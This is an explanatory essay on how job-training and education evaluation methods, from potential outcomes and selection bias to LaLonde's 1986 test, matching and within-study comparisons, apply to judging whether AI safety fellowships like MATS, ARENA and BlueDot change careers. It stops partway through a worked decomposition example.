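# Lessons from job-training and education program evaluation for AI safety field-building

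## Why do successful alumni not show that a program worked?

Successful alumni do not show that a program worked, because they might have done well without it. Program evaluation tries to measure how much a course, a school or a public service changes what happens to the people who go through it. *Designing Reliable Impact Evaluations* (Orr, Bell and Klerman, 2011) dates serious evaluation of US government job training to the 1960s, and economists have argued about the methods ever since. AI safety field-building is a much younger effort to bring more people into research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Training programs are a large part of it, and the people who run and fund them face the same problem as the job-training economists in judging whether a program made a difference.

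MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) runs a twelve-week research fellowship, mainly in Berkeley and London. Most fellows carry out their own research project, which they scope with a mentor in the early weeks, according to the guide *Applying to MATS*. Many mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. MATS offers the January 2027 cohort a stipend of $6,400 a month, a computing budget, housing, meals and travel. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) runs a five-week bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to do technical safety work. BlueDot Impact's courses are online, free and much less intensive. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks, and consists of reading, writing and expert-led video discussions among about eight people.

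Places are scarce, especially on in-person programs. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship and 126 (5.7%) received offers. ARENA had 571 applications for its summer 2026 bootcamp, and 27 people started, just under 5%. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us* page, but it still turns away more than half of the applicants to its introductory AGI Strategy course, according to its *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*.

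Programs like these usually report their success as the share of alumni who go on to relevant work. MATS reports that 75% of the people who graduated before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of a course. Such a figure equals the program's effect only if none of those alumni would have got there without it, which is hard to believe of applicants who were already keen. ARENA reports that when its summer 2026 bootcamp ended, six of the 26 people who finished it had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, and that all six had their offers before the bootcamp began. The bootcamp may well have made them better at those jobs, but it did not get them the offers, and a count of alumni in the field a year later would still include all six.

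### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians make the question exact by defining two possible outcomes for each person. $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome for person $i$ with the program, and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome for the same person without it. In a study of job training, $Y$ might be earnings in a given year. For a fellowship, it might be 1 if the person works in AI safety two years later and 0 if not. Jerzy Neyman devised this notation for randomized experiments in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin later extended it to studies without random assignment. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) uses it to review the four decades of work that followed Robert LaLonde's 1986 test of job-training estimates.

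We observe only one of the two outcomes for each person, $Y_i(1)$ for a fellow or $Y_i(0)$ for a rejected applicant. The other, called the counterfactual, is hypothetical. "Without the program" means whatever the person would have done instead, which could include another course. MATS advises people who want to get in to try ARENA first, so a rejected MATS applicant may well be taking ARENA a few months later.

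Let $W_i = 1$ for people who took part and $W_i = 0$ for people who did not, and let $E$ stand for an average. The program effect is then

$$E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid W_i = 1],$$

the average difference, among participants, between what did happen and what would have happened to them. It covers participants only. A fellowship could do a great deal for the people it admits and very little for the people it rejects, or the reverse, and this quantity would not register the difference.

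What an evaluator can calculate directly is the gap between the average outcome of participants and the average outcome of some group of outsiders:

$$E[Y_i(1) \mid W_i = 1] - E[Y_i(0) \mid W_i = 0].$$

Now subtract and add the same term, $E[Y_i(0) \mid W_i = 1]$, which is how participants would have fared without the program. The gap splits in two:

$$\underbrace{E[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0) \mid W_i = 1]}_{\text{program effect}} \; + \; \underbrace{E[Y_i(0) \mid W_i = 1] - E[Y_i(0) \mid W_i = 0]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

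Selection bias is the part of the gap between alumni and outsiders that would exist even if the program did nothing. The rest is the program's effect. This split follows from algebra and holds for any program and any group of outsiders. More data doesn't separate the two parts. An evaluator with ten thousand alumni and ten thousand outsiders can measure the gap very precisely and still not know how much of it is selection bias and how much is the program's effect.

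### An invented fellowship

Suppose a fellowship has 100 fellows, and 70 of them work in the field two years later, but 50 would have done so without the fellowship. Of 100 rejected applicants, 30 work in the field. The observed gap between fellows and rejected applicants is 70 − 30 = 40 percentage points. Of that gap, 70 − 50 = 20 points are the program effect and 50 − 30 = 20 points are selection bias.

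A director who quotes the 70% alumni figure as the fellowship's achievement overstates its effect by 50 careers. Comparing alumni with rejected applicants cuts the error from 50 percentage points to 20, but the estimate is still twice the true effect.

The trouble is that nobody can look up the 50. The 70 and the 30 come from alumni pages and a few hours of searching online. The 50 describes a world in which the fellowship never admitted these people, and the two observed numbers are compatible with almost any value for it:

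| Fellows who would have entered the field anyway (unobserved) | Program effect | Selection bias | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | +40 | 0 | 40 |
| 50 of 100 | +20 | +20 | 40 |
| 70 of 100 | 0 | +40 | 40 |
| 80 of 100 | −10 | +50 | 40 |

In the last row the fellowship does harm, perhaps because it keeps people from job applications at a bad time or puts them off the work, but its alumni page would look the same.

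Even the true average effect of 20 points is a net figure. It would be the same whether the fellowship brought in 20 people and drove away none, or brought in 25 and drove away five who would otherwise have stayed.

### Which way the bias runs

Selection bias can make a program look better or worse than it is, depending on who joins and whom the evaluator compares them with. In job-training evaluations, the direction of the bias can change easily.

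People tend to enter job training at a low point, typically just after losing a job. Some evaluators in the 1960s compared trainees' earnings after the program with their earnings before it. Orr and colleagues explain that this overstated the effect, because many trainees would have found work again without the training. Comparing trainees with ordinary workers in steady jobs makes the bias negative instead, since trainees would have earned less than those workers with or without the program. A useful program can then look harmful. For example, if the effect is +10 and the bias is −30, the observed gap is −20. Comparing trainees with outsiders whose recent earnings were just as low makes the bias positive again. Orr and colleagues point out that many of those outsiders always earn little, whereas the trainees are having a bad spell, so the trainees' earnings recover while the outsiders' stay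 low.

Selective fellowships admit people whose careers are already advancing. MATS looks for evidence of commitment to the mission, a record of research or relevant skill, and credible references. ARENA's first listed criterion is how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. BlueDot Impact looks for people who are "already taking action", for instance by applying for roles, going to events or building things. These criteria are sensible, but they are also good predictors of who would end up in the field without the program, which is $Y_i(0)$. The better a program is at selecting such people, the more its alumni will outperform the applicants it rejected, even if the teaching adds nothing. Before-and-after comparisons also fail when participants' careers were already advancing.

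Rejected applicants can also make progress without the program. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) looked up a few people whom BlueDot had turned down for its alignment course. Their LinkedIn profiles suggested that they were now seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already done so. This spot check is too small to give a rate, but it shows that evaluators can't assume participants would have made no progress without the program.

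Comparing fellows with rejected applicants is more likely to overstate a program's effect than to understate it. The bias could run the other way if the comparison group includes many people who already had job offers from leading labs and so never applied for the fellowship or turned down a place.

### How evaluators try to remove it

All the designs below are ways to estimate the same missing number, the average outcome participants would have had without the program (the 50 in the example). They differ in the data they use to estimate it and in how much one has to assume.

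**Random assignment.** In a randomized trial, eligible applicants receive offers by chance, and those who miss out form the control group. Because the draw does not depend on the applicants' characteristics, the two groups would have had the same outcomes on average without the program, and the bias term is zero apart from luck. Analysts use a statistical test to estimate how large a gap luck alone could plausibly produce. If the invented fellowship had drawn its 100 fellows by chance from 200 equally promising applicants, about 50 of the 100 left out would have entered the field, and the gap would have been close to the true 20. Analysts compare everyone who got an offer with everyone who did not, including people who never turned up (eight of the people ARENA selected for summer 2026 could not attend). Dropping the no-shows would reintroduce selection bias, because people do not stay away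 at random.

Some schools and programs with more eligible applicants than places hold an **admission lottery** to be fair. The lottery creates a randomized trial even if nobody planned one, and an evaluator who obtains the list of winners and losers can use it years later. The estimate applies only to people who entered the lottery, not to anyone admitted by another route. A selective program can screen applicants as usual and draw lots only among those who meet its standards.

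**Matching.** When participants were not chosen by chance, an evaluator can pair each one with a nonparticipant who has similar recorded characteristics, such as age, education and past earnings. Exact matches become rare when there are many characteristics, so researchers often match on the propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics takes part. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that matching on this score alone is enough to remove the bias that comes from the recorded characteristics. Imbens and Xu set out two conditions for the method. There must be nonparticipants who resemble the participants (overlap), and among people with the same recorded characteristics, taking part must be unrelated to how they would have done without the program (unconfoundedness). The second condition is hard for a fellowship to meet. If two applicants have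 the same degree and publications and a mentor picks one after an interview, the mentor probably saw something that is missing from the data. No test can prove that the condition holds, but a pretest, which measures the outcome before the program begins, can cast doubt on it. The program cannot have affected a pretest, so if the matched groups differ on one that the evaluator did not use for matching, they probably differ in other hidden ways.

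**Regression discontinuity** can be used when a program scores its applicants and admits everyone above a cutoff. Applicants a point above the cutoff and a point below it should be nearly the same kind of people, but only those above get in. The evaluator plots later outcomes against the score and looks for a jump at the cutoff. If outcomes would have changed smoothly across the cutoff without the program, the jump is the program's effect on people near it. The score must actually decide admission, and no one may nudge favorites over the cutoff. MATS's summer 2026 admissions partly fit this design. In its largest track, roughly the top 600 applicants on a composite score went through to the mentors, who then ranked them by their own judgment (MATS, 2026). The cutoff therefore decided which applicants the mentors considered, but not which of them became fellows. Even when the score fully decides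 admission, the design only estimates the effect on the last few people admitted, so a fellowship that expects most of its value to come from two or three exceptional fellows would learn little about them.

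## How far off were the non-experimental estimates of job training?

They were far enough off to make a useful program look harmful. In the best-known test, from 1986, a randomized trial found that male trainees gained $886 a year. Estimates made without the trial's control group ranged from a loss of $15,578 to a gain of $1,714. Economists at the US Department of Labor had encountered the problem more than a decade earlier.

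### The dip before enrollment

In 1972 the economist Orley Ashenfelter became head of a new evaluation office at the Department of Labor. One of its tasks was to find out whether training under the Manpower Development and Training Act raised people's incomes. In *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor*, Ashenfelter (2014) recalls that the office linked the program's records to Social Security data, which gave it an earnings history for every trainee. The program had not assigned training places at random, so the office compared trainees with a random sample of workers.

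The trainees earned less than the comparison workers both before and after the program. Ashenfelter therefore subtracted the rise in the comparison workers' earnings from the rise in the trainees' earnings. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap between the two groups that stays the same over time.

This gap did not stay the same. Trainees' earnings fell sharply just before they enrolled, a pattern that Ashenfelter described in a 1978 paper and that economists now call Ashenfelter's dip. Some invented figures show the damage it does:

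| Average earnings | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees, with the program | $10,000 | $6,000 | $10,500 |
| The same trainees, without it (unobserved) | $10,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Workers in steady jobs | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The program effect here is $500. A before-and-after comparison that starts from the year before training gives $10,500 − $6,000 = $4,500, nine times the true effect. Difference-in-differences also gives $4,500, because the steady workers' earnings did not change, so there is nothing to subtract. Starting from two years before training gives the right answer, but only because these trainees' earnings would have recovered completely without the program. If they had lost their old jobs for good and would have kept earning $6,000, the correct estimate would be $4,500. The evaluator can't tell which case applies, because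 an evaluator sees only the first and third rows, which are the same in both.

A control group can show whether the dip is temporary. Smith (1996), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, used the control group from a randomized trial of training under the Job Training Partnership Act, a later federal program. The control group's average earnings returned to their pre-dip level within six months of random assignment among adult men, adult women, and young people of both sexes. They then kept rising for everyone except adult men. Before-and-after estimates were therefore much too high. Difference-in-differences also tended to overstate the effect, even when Smith used comparison groups made up entirely of people eligible for the program, because earnings in most of those groups did not grow in the same way.

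Ashenfelter concluded that only random assignment was a transparent and credible solution. He argued for it at a 1974 conference, when the proposal was very controversial.

### LaLonde removes the control group

The National Supported Work Demonstration was one of the first large US social programs to assign places at random. The Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation (MDRC) ran it in the mid-1970s for people who had great trouble finding work. The women were long-term welfare recipients, and the men were former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. Applicants had to be unemployed and to have held a regular job for no more than three of the previous six months (Calónico and Smith 2015, *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration*).

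The program guaranteed each trainee a job for 9 to 18 months. Trainees worked in crews of three to five and met often with a counselor. In Hartford, some worked at a gas station and others at a printing shop. The jobs paid less than regular ones, with raises for good work and attendance. When the time ran out, trainees had to find ordinary employment. At ten sites, MDRC randomly assigned 6,616 qualified applicants either to these jobs or to a control group that got nothing from the program. This produced very similar groups. In the year before the program, the women assigned to jobs had earned $393 on average, and those in the control group $395.

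LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, used this trial to test the methods that economists relied on when they had no control group. The test needed people with earnings data from before and after the program, which left 297 male trainees and 425 male controls, and 600 female trainees and 585 female controls. Their average earnings, in 1982 dollars, were:

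| | 1975 | After the program (men 1978, women 1979) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male trainees | $3,066 | $5,976 | +$2,910 |
| Male control group | $3,027 | $5,090 | +$2,063 |
| Female trainees | $895 | $4,670 | +$3,775 |
| Female control group | $877 | $3,819 | +$2,942 |

The benchmarks are the differences in earnings between trainees and controls after the program, $886 for men and $851 for women. Comparing trainees' earnings before and after the program would have given estimates of $2,910 for men and $3,775 for women. The control group's earnings also rose by most of those amounts.

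The experimental benchmarks are uncertain, especially the one for men. The men's benchmark has a standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance) of $476, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −$50 to $1,820. The women's runs from about $250 to $1,450. Calónico and Smith mention later work with administrative records that found lasting gains for the women and none for the men. Still, many of LaLonde's non-experimental estimates missed the benchmarks by far more than this uncertainty can explain.

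LaLonde next replaced the control group with men from existing surveys, as an evaluator without a control group would have had to do. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows American households over many years, supplied 2,493 men. The Current Population Survey (CPS), which the government uses to calculate the unemployment rate, supplied 15,992, whose records were matched to Social Security earnings. Both groups were older than the trainees and had earned much more. On average, the trainees were about 25 and had earned $3,066 in 1975, compared with about 35 and $19,056 for the PSID men and about 33 and $13,650 for the CPS men. LaLonde therefore also built smaller groups that looked more like the trainees, such as CPS men who were out of work in March 1976 and had been below the poverty line in 1975.

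With each group LaLonde tried the standard methods of the day. The crudest was the raw gap in earnings after the program. Regression could adjust that gap for age, schooling and race. Difference-in-differences compared the growth in earnings since 1975. Other versions held 1975 earnings constant, to allow for the dip, and the fullest one adjusted for everything on record, including marriage and past employment. Some of the results for men were:

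| Men compared with trainees | Raw gap | Adjusted for age, schooling, race | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted for everything recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental control group | $886 | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| PSID, all | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| PSID, out of work in spring 1975 or 1976 | $697 | −$509 | $242 | $397 |
| CPS, all | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |
| CPS, out of work and poor | −$1,300 | $224 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

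The choice of method hardly changes the estimate when trainees are compared with the real control group, but with survey groups it determines whether the program appears to have helped or harmed them. Most of the difference-in-differences estimates are fairly close to the benchmark, but LaLonde points out that evaluators would have had good reasons to distrust that method. The trainees were younger than the survey men, so their earnings would have grown faster even without the program, and their earnings had also just dipped. Adjusting for age, which looks like an improvement, changed the estimate for the full PSID sample from $425 to −$749.

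LaLonde also tried a more elaborate method that James Heckman had proposed in 1978. It models both who enrolls and what people earn, to account for hidden traits that affect both. For men, its estimates ranged from −$1,333 to $213. These were usually closer to the true effect than the comparable simpler estimates, but they were still imprecise, and most were negative even though the true effect was positive.

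For women, the non-experimental estimates ranged from −$3,363 to $3,578, compared with the benchmark of $851. Estimates from the same surveys and methods were usually too low for men and too high for women.

LaLonde warned policymakers that evaluations without random assignment could contain "large and unknown biases". A study of one program can't show how large such errors usually are; that takes reviews covering many programs. But LaLonde's study did change what economists were willing to believe. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2021) credits Ashenfelter's and LaLonde's results with giving an important impetus to the work on natural experiments by that year's economics prizewinners.

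### Matching seems to work

For more than a decade, LaLonde's paper served as an argument against evaluating programs without a control group. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba then reanalyzed his data in a project that began in a 1996 graduate class at Harvard. They had to find a machine that could still read LaLonde's tapes, and they recovered only the data on men.

In a 1999 paper they kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, 185 trainees and 260 controls, to adjust for two years of past earnings instead of one. These men had been worse off than LaLonde's full sample, and many had probably been unemployed for a long time. The experimental benchmark in this subsample is $1,794, twice LaLonde's figure for men, so the program also seems to have helped them more.

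Dehejia and Wahba then estimated propensity scores, discarded the survey men whose scores were lower than any trainee's, and compared trainees with the survey men who had similar scores. The resulting estimates were close to $1,794. They explained that LaLonde's regressions had used thousands of men who were very different from the trainees, and that matching excluded those men.

This was good news for anyone who could not run a randomized trial, and matching became popular in economics. Smith and Todd (2003), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, tried the method on the same program and found that its success was fragile, because the estimates changed a great deal with the variables in the propensity score and the subsample of men. An evaluator without a benchmark could easily have made other reasonable choices and got a different answer.

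The version that did best in Smith and Todd's tests combined matching with difference-in-differences. They think this is because trainees and survey men lived in different places and the two data sources measured earnings in different ways. Both problems create a gap that stays constant over time. Subtracting earlier earnings removes that gap, but it would not remove hidden differences that change over time.

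Calónico and Smith later described the original matching result as a set of "cheery conclusions" that depended on the sample and the estimation. This is the same Jeffrey Smith who wrote with Todd, so he is not a neutral party. The dispute is partly about what counts as success. Dehejia and Wahba showed that matching can recover the right answer from survey data, but Smith and Todd argue that an evaluator needs to know in advance which sample and variables will do so.

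### Better estimators, and a test they fail

Imbens and Xu returned to the dispute in 2025 with methods that did not exist in 1986 or 1999, several of them based on machine learning. They used Dehejia and Wahba's 185 trainees and the full CPS and PSID samples. The raw gaps were −$8,497 with the CPS and −$15,204 with the PSID, against a benchmark of +$1,794, so using them as estimates of the program's effect would have produced errors of more than $10,000 and about $17,000.

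They first checked overlap by plotting the propensity scores of trainees and outsiders side by side. In the randomized trial, the two plots nearly coincide. In the survey samples, many trainees have no outsiders with comparable scores, and a large share of the outsiders have almost no chance of being trainees. A regression still produces an estimate by extending a line fitted to men who earn $15,000 or $20,000 down to men who earn $1,500. Each method extends the line differently, so the estimates differ.

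Trimming means dropping the people who have no counterpart in the other group. Imbens and Xu estimated how likely each person was to belong to the experiment, dropped those beyond preset limits, and then paired each remaining trainee with the most similar outsider. Because trimming removed some trainees too, they recalculated the benchmark from the randomized trial for the trimmed samples:

| | CPS, full | CPS, trimmed | PSID, full | PSID, trimmed |
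|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 185 | 164 | 185 | 80 |
| Outsiders | 15,992 | 164 | 2,490 | 80 |
| Experimental benchmark | $1,794 | $1,911 | $1,794 | $306 |
| Raw gap | −$8,497 | $1,483 | −$15,204 | −$1,505 |
| Adjusted estimates | All positive, several near the benchmark | Close together, around the benchmark | From $4 to $2,420 | Close together, all negative |

Losing 99% of the CPS men reduces precision less than one might expect, because the small number of trainees was already the main limit. If outcomes vary equally among $N_1$ trainees and $N_0$ outsiders, the standard error of the gap in their average outcomes is proportional to $\sqrt{1/N_1 + 1/N_0}$. With 185 trainees, going from 15,992 outsiders to 185 raises the standard error by about 40%.

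Much of the accuracy that people had credited to clever estimators came from trimming. In the trimmed CPS sample, even the unadjusted gap is within about $430 of the benchmark. Trimming also brought the methods' estimates closer together in the PSID sample, but they converged on negative numbers when the benchmark was positive. With only 80 pairs, the standard errors are large and the difference from the benchmark is not statistically significant, but the result is hardly a success. Trimming also changed which trainees the estimates describe. The $306 is the effect on the 80 trainees who had a counterpart in the PSID, and it is little guide to the effect on the other 105.

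Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, which replaces the outcome with a variable measured before the training, so that the true effect is zero. They used 1975 earnings. They removed 1975 earnings and employment from the characteristics they adjusted for, trimmed the samples again and reran all the estimators. The estimate from the randomized trial was near zero, as it should be. In both survey samples, trimmed or not, every method produced a large negative estimate that was statistically different from zero. Future trainees were already earning less in 1975 than men in the surveys with the same age, schooling, marital status, race and 1974 record.

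A failed placebo test does not prove that the main estimate is wrong. The main analysis also adjusts for 1975 earnings, which may be the only adjustment the placebo test lacked. Or the trainees may have differed in something unrecorded, such as perseverance, that would still affect their earnings in 1978. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Failing it removes a reason to trust the estimate, and without a randomized trial for comparison, an evaluator would have had few other reasons to trust it.

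There is also evidence that the good result with the CPS was partly luck. Imbens and Xu estimated separate effects for trainees with different characteristics. These ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the full CPS sample, where more than a quarter of the trainees appeared to have lost money from the program. The CPS average was still close to the benchmark because the errors in the two directions roughly cancelled. Trimming improved the separate estimates considerably. But when Imbens and Xu applied the modern methods to LaLonde's original sample of men, the methods again agreed with each other and missed the benchmark, mostly with negative estimates. They conclude that the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's subsample with the CPS looks like an outlier and may have given researchers false confidence.

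### Why estimators that agree can all be wrong

All these methods estimate the same quantity, the gap between participants and outsiders with the same recorded characteristics. Write $X_i$ for those characteristics. The split from the previous section works here too:

$$\underbrace{E[Y_i \mid W_i = 1] - E\{E[Y_i \mid W_i = 0, X_i] \mid W_i = 1\}}_{\text{adjusted gap}}$$

$$= \; \text{program effect} \; + \; \underbrace{E\{E[Y_i(0) \mid W_i = 1, X_i] - E[Y_i(0) \mid W_i = 0, X_i] \mid W_i = 1\}}_{\text{selection bias left after adjustment}}$$

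The last term is the difference between how participants and nonparticipants with identical records would have done without the program. It is zero if unconfoundedness holds. Matching, weighting and machine learning are different ways of calculating the left-hand side, the adjusted gap. When they agree, the evaluator has probably measured that gap well but has learned nothing about the last term, because none of these methods uses data that bear on it.

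In the invented fellowship from earlier, 70 of 100 fellows enter the field and the true effect is 20 percentage points. If the evaluator matches fellows to rejected applicants with the same degree and publications, and 40% of those applicants enter the field, the adjusted gap is 30 percentage points. Ten good methods applied to the same data would all give estimates of about 30 points, which is 10 points too high.

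LaLonde had found a real case of this in 1986. One comparison group was 118 women from the PSID who were on welfare in 1975 and not working in 1976. They had earned $937 in 1975, almost the same as the female trainees' $895, so they passed the obvious pretest. The different methods also gave similar estimates, from $2,915 to $3,145, but the benchmark was $851. Despite the similar earnings in 1975, the groups had very different prospects. The experimental control group was earning $3,819 by 1979 without any help from the program, while the comparison group was earning only $1,602.

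An error of that size could change a decision. The program cost about $9,100 per woman, after subtracting the value of the trainees' work. If the yearly gains lasted, they would cover that cost in about three years at $3,000 a year, but in almost eleven years at $851.

A method could also fail a check on pre-training earnings and still give an accurate estimate. Another comparison with PSID women gave $870, only $19 from the experimental estimate. Yet the same method showed a gap of about $1,500 in 1975 earnings, before anyone had been trained. LaLonde remarks that few economists would have reported that estimate. They would have been right not to, because the survey data alone could not show that it was accurate.

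Longer earnings histories make these checks much stronger. Imbens and Xu contrast the job-training data with a survey of people who played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s, which researchers used to study how prize money affects work. That survey included six years of earnings before the win, and its placebo tests came out well. With six years of data, researchers can better distinguish a group in a temporary slump from one that always earns little.

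### What carries over to selective fellowships

Neither the dollar figures nor the sign of the bias carries over to AI safety fellowships. The huge negative gaps arose because LaLonde compared men who had very poor job prospects with the general workforce, whereas comparing fellows with rejected applicants is more likely to bias the estimate upward. Even in federal job training, Smith found some evidence that staff favored the most employable applicants, a practice known as cream-skimming. Still, the Supported Work results are a reason to be cautious about assuming a direction, because the bias usually had opposite signs for men and women in that one program.

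Ashenfelter's dip probably has no exact counterpart in research fellowships, since most applicants' careers have not just collapsed, but people may well apply when their careers are about to change. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that moves into and out of work and job-seeking explained participation in job training better than earnings did, and suggest that training often works as a form of job search. Someone who is finishing a doctorate or has just quit a software job will also do something new within the year, with or without a fellowship. Evaluators can ask about these changes on the application form. If they don't, they will credit the program with some moves that would have happened anyway. If nobody in a cohort worked in AI safety beforehand, comparing the number who do before and after the program can never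 show a decrease.

Fellowship evaluators have an advantage that LaLonde lacked. Rejected applicants fill in the same form in the same month as fellows, and evaluators can ask both groups the same follow-up questions. This avoids the mismatched data sources that concerned Smith and Todd. Smith's results suggest that this helps but is not enough. In the job-training trial, using eligible people from the same towns who answered the same surveys generally gave better estimates than using a national sample, but those estimates were still far off.

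Overlap is easy to check but could easily fail. MATS turned down about 2,000 people in summer 2026, so there are many people to compare fellows with. But if it admitted every applicant with an outstanding research record, those fellows have no counterpart among the people it rejected. Trimming would remove these fellows, who may matter most to the program, and shrink an already small sample. With 80 pairs left after trimming, Imbens and Xu's estimate of a $306 gain was too noisy to rule out a loss, and many fellowship cohorts are no larger than that.

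Placebo tests are harder to run for a fellowship than for job training. Earnings vary from person to person in every year before a job-training program, so comparing past earnings can reveal hidden differences between the groups. Whether someone works in AI safety is a poor measure for this test, because almost no applicants do before the program, and two groups with nobody in the field will pass however different their prospects are. An evaluator would need earlier measures that vary, such as safety papers written or hours spent on safety projects in each of the previous three years. Programs would have to collect these from everyone who applies, before deciding whom to admit.

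## When does a comparison without random assignment come close?

A comparison without random assignment comes closest to the result of a randomized trial when the evaluator has a good measure of the outcome from before the program and compares participants with nonparticipants who face the same local conditions. Evaluators of school programs can often do both, because pupils take similar tests every year. Evaluators of job training have found this harder, and it is harder still for a fellowship that tries to change people's careers.

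### Testing a method against a randomized trial

Researchers now call what LaLonde did with Supported Work a within-study comparison. It sets a non-experimental estimate against a randomized trial of the same program, and both estimates use the same participants. Let $\bar Y_T$ be the participants' average outcome, $\bar Y_C$ the control group's, and $\bar Y_N$ the comparison group's after whatever adjustments the evaluator makes. The error in the non-experimental estimate is then

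$$(\bar Y_T - \bar Y_N) - (\bar Y_T - \bar Y_C) = \bar Y_C - \bar Y_N.$$

A researcher can test a comparison group without any data on participants, by checking whether its average outcome matches the control group's. The participants' average outcome is the same whichever group they are compared with, so it cancels out of the difference between the two estimates. Neither group went through the program, so the program can't explain a gap between them.

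Other reviewers have compared randomized trials with non-randomized studies of similar programs. *Nonexperimental Versus Experimental Estimates of Earnings Impacts* (Glazerman, Levy and Myers, 2003) describes a large comparison of this kind by Lipsey and Wilson, which covered 74 reviews across applied psychology. The average effect was 0.46 standard deviations in the randomized trials and 0.41 in the other studies (a standard deviation measures how widely outcomes spread around their average). But within single topics, the two kinds of study differed by as much as 1.6 standard deviations. Nobody can tell how much of that difference came from the methods, because the studies also covered different programs and people, a problem that within-study comparisons avoid.

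Part of the measured error is luck, because the averages for the control and comparison groups both come from samples. The earnings of LaLonde's male trainees and controls had a standard deviation of roughly $6,300. If earnings vary as much in the comparison group, a non-experimental method with no bias will still typically miss the control group's average by about $700 when each group has 100 people, and by about $180 when each has 1,500. Luck can also bring a badly biased estimate close to the benchmark. Even two randomized trials of the same program often seem to disagree. If each has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, they will agree on whether it is statistically significant only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

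### Twelve tests with earnings as the outcome

Glazerman and colleagues pooled 12 within-study comparisons of nine programs. Four of the 12 used data from the Supported Work program. All the programs tried to raise earnings through training or employment services, and about half were compulsory.

The 12 studies contained 1,150 estimates of error, and the largest errors were more than $10,000 a year in either direction. The average error, ignoring its sign, was about $1,100 a year after weighting for sample size. That is large, since control group members in many of the studies earned about $10,000 a year, and it could easily change a decision. Job Corps, a federal training program for disadvantaged young people, cost about $16,500 per trainee, and evaluators justified the expense by a gain of about $1,200 a year. An estimate $800 lower might have led them to recommend closing the program.

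Some choices went with smaller errors:

| What the evaluator used | Average size of error, per year |
|---|---|
| Comparison group from the same labor market | $885 |
| Comparison group from a national survey | $2,131 |
| Earnings from before the program | $1,003 |
| No earnings from before the program | $1,591 |
| A method that passed a check on pre-program data | $1,103 |
| A method that failed such a check | $2,870 |

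Checks on pre-program data were good at exposing the worst methods, but the methods that passed still had errors of more than $1,000. Errors averaged about $2,700 in trials with fewer than 500 controls and $800 in trials with more than 1,500, though some of that difference is probably due to chance.

The rows in the table overlap because evaluators who relied on a national survey often had poor background data as well. Glazerman and colleagues used a regression to try to separate the effects of these features. Using earlier earnings still helped. A local comparison group seemed to cut the error by about $600, but the standard error was about $1,000, so this review alone does not establish that being local matters. As adjustment methods, regression and matching did about equally well, and using both was better. In one version of the analysis, the expected error was $5,775 with no adjustment,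 $2,550 with regression, $3,312 with matching and $1,038 with both.

Across all 1,150 estimates, overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled. The average error was about −$600, or −$217 after weighting. That might reassure someone averaging over many evaluations of many programs, but it helps little when evaluating a single program. Smith and Todd's estimates for Supported Work, for example, were on average well over $1,000 too low.

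Bloom, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2002), in *Can Nonexperimental Comparison Group Methods Match the Findings from a Random Assignment*, found the same pattern in compulsory welfare-to-work programs in six states. Errors could be large at a single site but tended to cancel out across many. Errors were also appreciably larger in the third to fifth years after random assignment than in the first two, which is a problem for studying long-term outcomes such as careers. Comparison groups from the same state gave somewhat more accurate estimates than groups from other states, and with a local group, simple methods did as well as complicated ones. These comparison groups were the control groups of other welfare offices. Nobody in them had chosen to stay out of a program, so the tests provide little evidence about the bias that arises when people decide for themselves whether to apply.

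### Three parts of the gap

Heckman, Ichimura and colleagues (1998), in *Characterizing Selection Bias Using Experimental Data*, worked out where the errors come from. They split the raw gap between a control group and a comparison group into three parts. The invented fellowship from the first section, where selection bias was 50 − 30 = 20 percentage points, shows how the split works. Suppose the evaluator also grades everyone's record at the time of application:

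| Record | Fellows | Would have entered anyway | Rejected applicants | Entered the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 20 | 12 | 0 | – |
| Strong | 60 | 30 | 20 | 8 |
| Promising | 20 | 8 | 60 | 18 |
| Weak | 0 | – | 20 | 4 |

**Some people have no counterpart in the other group.** These are the outstanding fellows and the weak rejected applicants, who together contribute 12 − 4 = 8 points to the gap.

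**A different mix of people.** Both groups include strong and promising applicants, but most fellows are strong and most rejected applicants are promising. For each of these grades, let $f$ and $g$ be its share of fellows and of rejected applicants, and let $a$ and $b$ be the rates at which the two groups would enter the field without the fellowship. The grade's contribution to the gap splits in two:

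$$fa - gb = \underbrace{b\,(f-g)}_{\text{different mix}} + \underbrace{f\,(a-b)}_{\text{unobserved differences}}$$

The mix contributes 40% × (0.6 − 0.2) = 16 points for the strong and 30% × (0.2 − 0.6) = −12 points for the promising, for a total of 4 points.

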